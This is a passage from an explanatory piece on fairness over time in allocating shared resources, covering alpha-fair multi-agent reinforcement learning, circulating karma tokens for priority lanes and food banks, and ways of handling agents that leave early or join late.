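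*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* weights each agent's potential improvement by (ν + V_i)^(−α), where V_i is the agent's expected reward from the start of the episode and ν is a small constant, set at 0.1. The usual remedy uses accumulated utility instead of expected reward. The agents update their behaviour one at a time in random order, and each update is limited in size. In the idealised version of the method, the fair score never falls. Any behaviour the agents settle on is an equilibrium, in which no agent could raise the score by changing its own behaviour alone, though several agents changing together might still raise it.

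The experiments used α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in CleanUp and Common Harvest. Apples in Common Harvest regrow only near other apples, so greedy agents can wipe them out. The baselines were HATRPO and HAPPO, two algorithms trained on total reward, and FMAPPO, the proportionally fair method of Xu and colleagues.

| | Common Harvest | CleanUp |
|---|---|---|
| Total apples, compared with utilitarian HATRPO and HAPPO | Slightly higher | Minimal advantage |
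| Effect of a higher alpha on equality | More equal, except for HAPPO at 1.5 | More equal |
| Compared with FMAPPO | HATRPO version about level; HAPPO version collected less but shared it more equally | FMAPPO seemed better |

Most of the threefold advantage in CleanUp therefore disappears against stronger utilitarian baselines. The fair agents still shared the apples more equally without collecting fewer, which is useful if it holds in harder environments. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the worst-off agents clearly did better under the fair objective, since most of the utilitarian group never learned to harvest. The comparison with stronger baselines is weak evidence about max-min because it measures equality only by the Gini coefficient, which can fall without the worst-off agent having more.

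Training became unstable when α was above 1. Suppose one agent expects a reward of 10 and another expects nothing. With ν = 0.1, the second agent's weight is about 10 times the first's at α = 0.5, 100 times at α = 1 and 1,000 times at α = 1.5. The group's learning then depends almost entirely on its worst learner, and if that agent is stuck, the updates become erratic. Smaller updates helped somewhat, and the HATRPO version in CleanUp at α = 1.5 limited each update to a tenth of the usual size.

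### Tokens that circulate

To give each agent its good rounds, a planner has to know which rounds those are. But if the planner asks drivers how urgent their journeys are before assigning places in a fast lane, they will all claim the greatest urgency. Elokda and colleagues cite a theorem by Aanund Hylland showing that, for a single decision with at least three options, any rule that is always efficient and never rewards lying must amount to choosing a person at random and following that person's preferences.

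Repeating the decision can remove the incentive to exaggerate urgency. Suppose that a fast lane has room for half of the drivers on each of two days, and that each driver has one token, good for one entry. On each day, a driver's journey is equally likely to have low urgency, L, or high urgency, H. Consider a driver whose journey on the first day has low urgency. Waiting is least attractive if everyone else saves their token for the second day. Using the token on the first day gains L for certain. Waiting gives a half chance of entry on a day when the average urgency is (L + H)/2, which is worth (L + H)/4. If H is more than 3L, waiting is better even in this case, so the driver has no reason to pretend that the first journey is urgent.

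With a fixed supply of tokens, somebody has to decide in advance how many days it should last, and a driver who makes an early mistake can't recover. Elokda and colleagues propose a "karma economy" in which the tokens circulate. Drivers bid for the fast lane each day, the highest bidders enter, and each pays the lowest winning bid. At the end of the day the system shares the payments among all drivers, equally or according to their access rights. Those who stay out therefore gain tokens for a more urgent day, and the average number of tokens per driver never changes.

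Applied over the long run, Nash's rule maximises the product of the users' long-run gains compared with having no fast lane. Elokda and colleagues calculate how this would affect 9,000 commuters on a highway that reserves a fifth of its capacity for priority lanes. The commuters fall into four groups with the same average urgency. One group's urgency is always 2, while another's is 9 on one day in eight and lower on the rest. Applying the rule to each day separately gives everyone the same chance of each time slot, however urgent the journey. Applying it over the long run gives commuters with occasional emergencies more of the best slots and fewer of the others, and every group does better than under the daily rule. Maximising total utility instead shuts out the steady group completely, because somebody else always has a more urgent journey.

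Under certain conditions, the long-run Nash solution is an equilibrium of the token market. This extends the argument for markets with equal budgets from several goods to several days. One sufficient condition is that the resource is so scarce that users get it only at their own highest level of urgency. In other cases, the Nash solution and the market equilibrium can differ. With a single resource and equal access rights, every user gets the same average share in the token market, but the Nash product may be highest when some users get more. Tokens could not support such a plan, because the other users would gain by exaggerating how often their needs are urgent.

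The equilibrium also assumes a large population of users who care as much about the distant future as about today. Feeding America, which uses a similar system to distribute donated food to food banks in the United States, provides some encouraging evidence. The food banks bid with "shares", and each day the system redistributes the payments among them according to how many people they serve. On a typical day, the food banks spend only a small part of their shares and save the rest for times when other donations are scarce, as the theory of karma would predict.

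### Agents who leave before their turn

Under long-run fairness, B receives nothing in round one and everything in round two to make up for it. But B may move away, lose its connection or, if the resource is food, die before round two. The final totals are then (4, 0), the same as if the planner had cared only about total utility.

It can also be unclear who is owed the compensation. In the Lyft test, Mobius balanced rides between zones. A rider who gave up waiting in the morning gains nothing when a neighbour gets a ride in the afternoon, even though the zone's total recovers.

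One reply is to include the risk of departure in the calculation, by supposing that round two takes place with probability p. If the planner applies α = 1 to expected utilities, A still gets all of round one as long as p is at least 25%. This is fair in that B has a valuable chance, but at p = 25% B will probably end up with nothing. If the planner instead applies α = 1 to each possible outcome and averages the scores, B must get something in round one whenever round two might not happen, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This second rule moves gradually from long-run fairness to fairness in each round as round two becomes less likely. A's share of round one is 89% when p is 90%, 65% when p is 50% and half when there is certainly no second round.

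Relying on expected utilities is easier to defend when departures are random and every agent is equally likely to be the one still waiting than when agents leave because they have been waiting. In the second case, the agents treated worst leave before the planner can make it up to them, and the totals of those who remain make the scheme look fairer than it was. Tokens have a related weakness, since drivers who expect to move away next month have little reason to save them.

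Shorter rounds reduce the problem, because fewer agents leave before the planner has made up for their earlier low shares. When Balasingam and colleagues had Mobius revise its schedule every 10 minutes instead of every 15, the throughputs of two zones stayed closer together. But shorter rounds do not help when the good and bad periods are long, as with a farm that needs irrigation in some years and not in others.

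Newcomers cause the opposite problem. In a test where several sensing applications shared five drones, one application joined after 30 minutes. Mobius immediately sent it all five drones because it had no accumulated throughput. A rule like this also gives agents a reason to leave and return under a new name. Balasingam and colleagues reduce the effect by discounting throughput from earlier rounds, which narrows the lead of long-standing applications. However, discounting also means that the planner compensates agents less for having done badly long ago.

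A planner can also guarantee a minimum in every round and apply the long-run rule to the rest. If each agent must have at least 0.2 in its bad round, both finish the two rounds with 3.4 instead of 4. If the minimum is 0.5, both finish with 2.5, the same as when the planner applies α = 1 to each round. The guarantee protects agents that leave early, and it is most valuable to those that could not get through a round with nothing.
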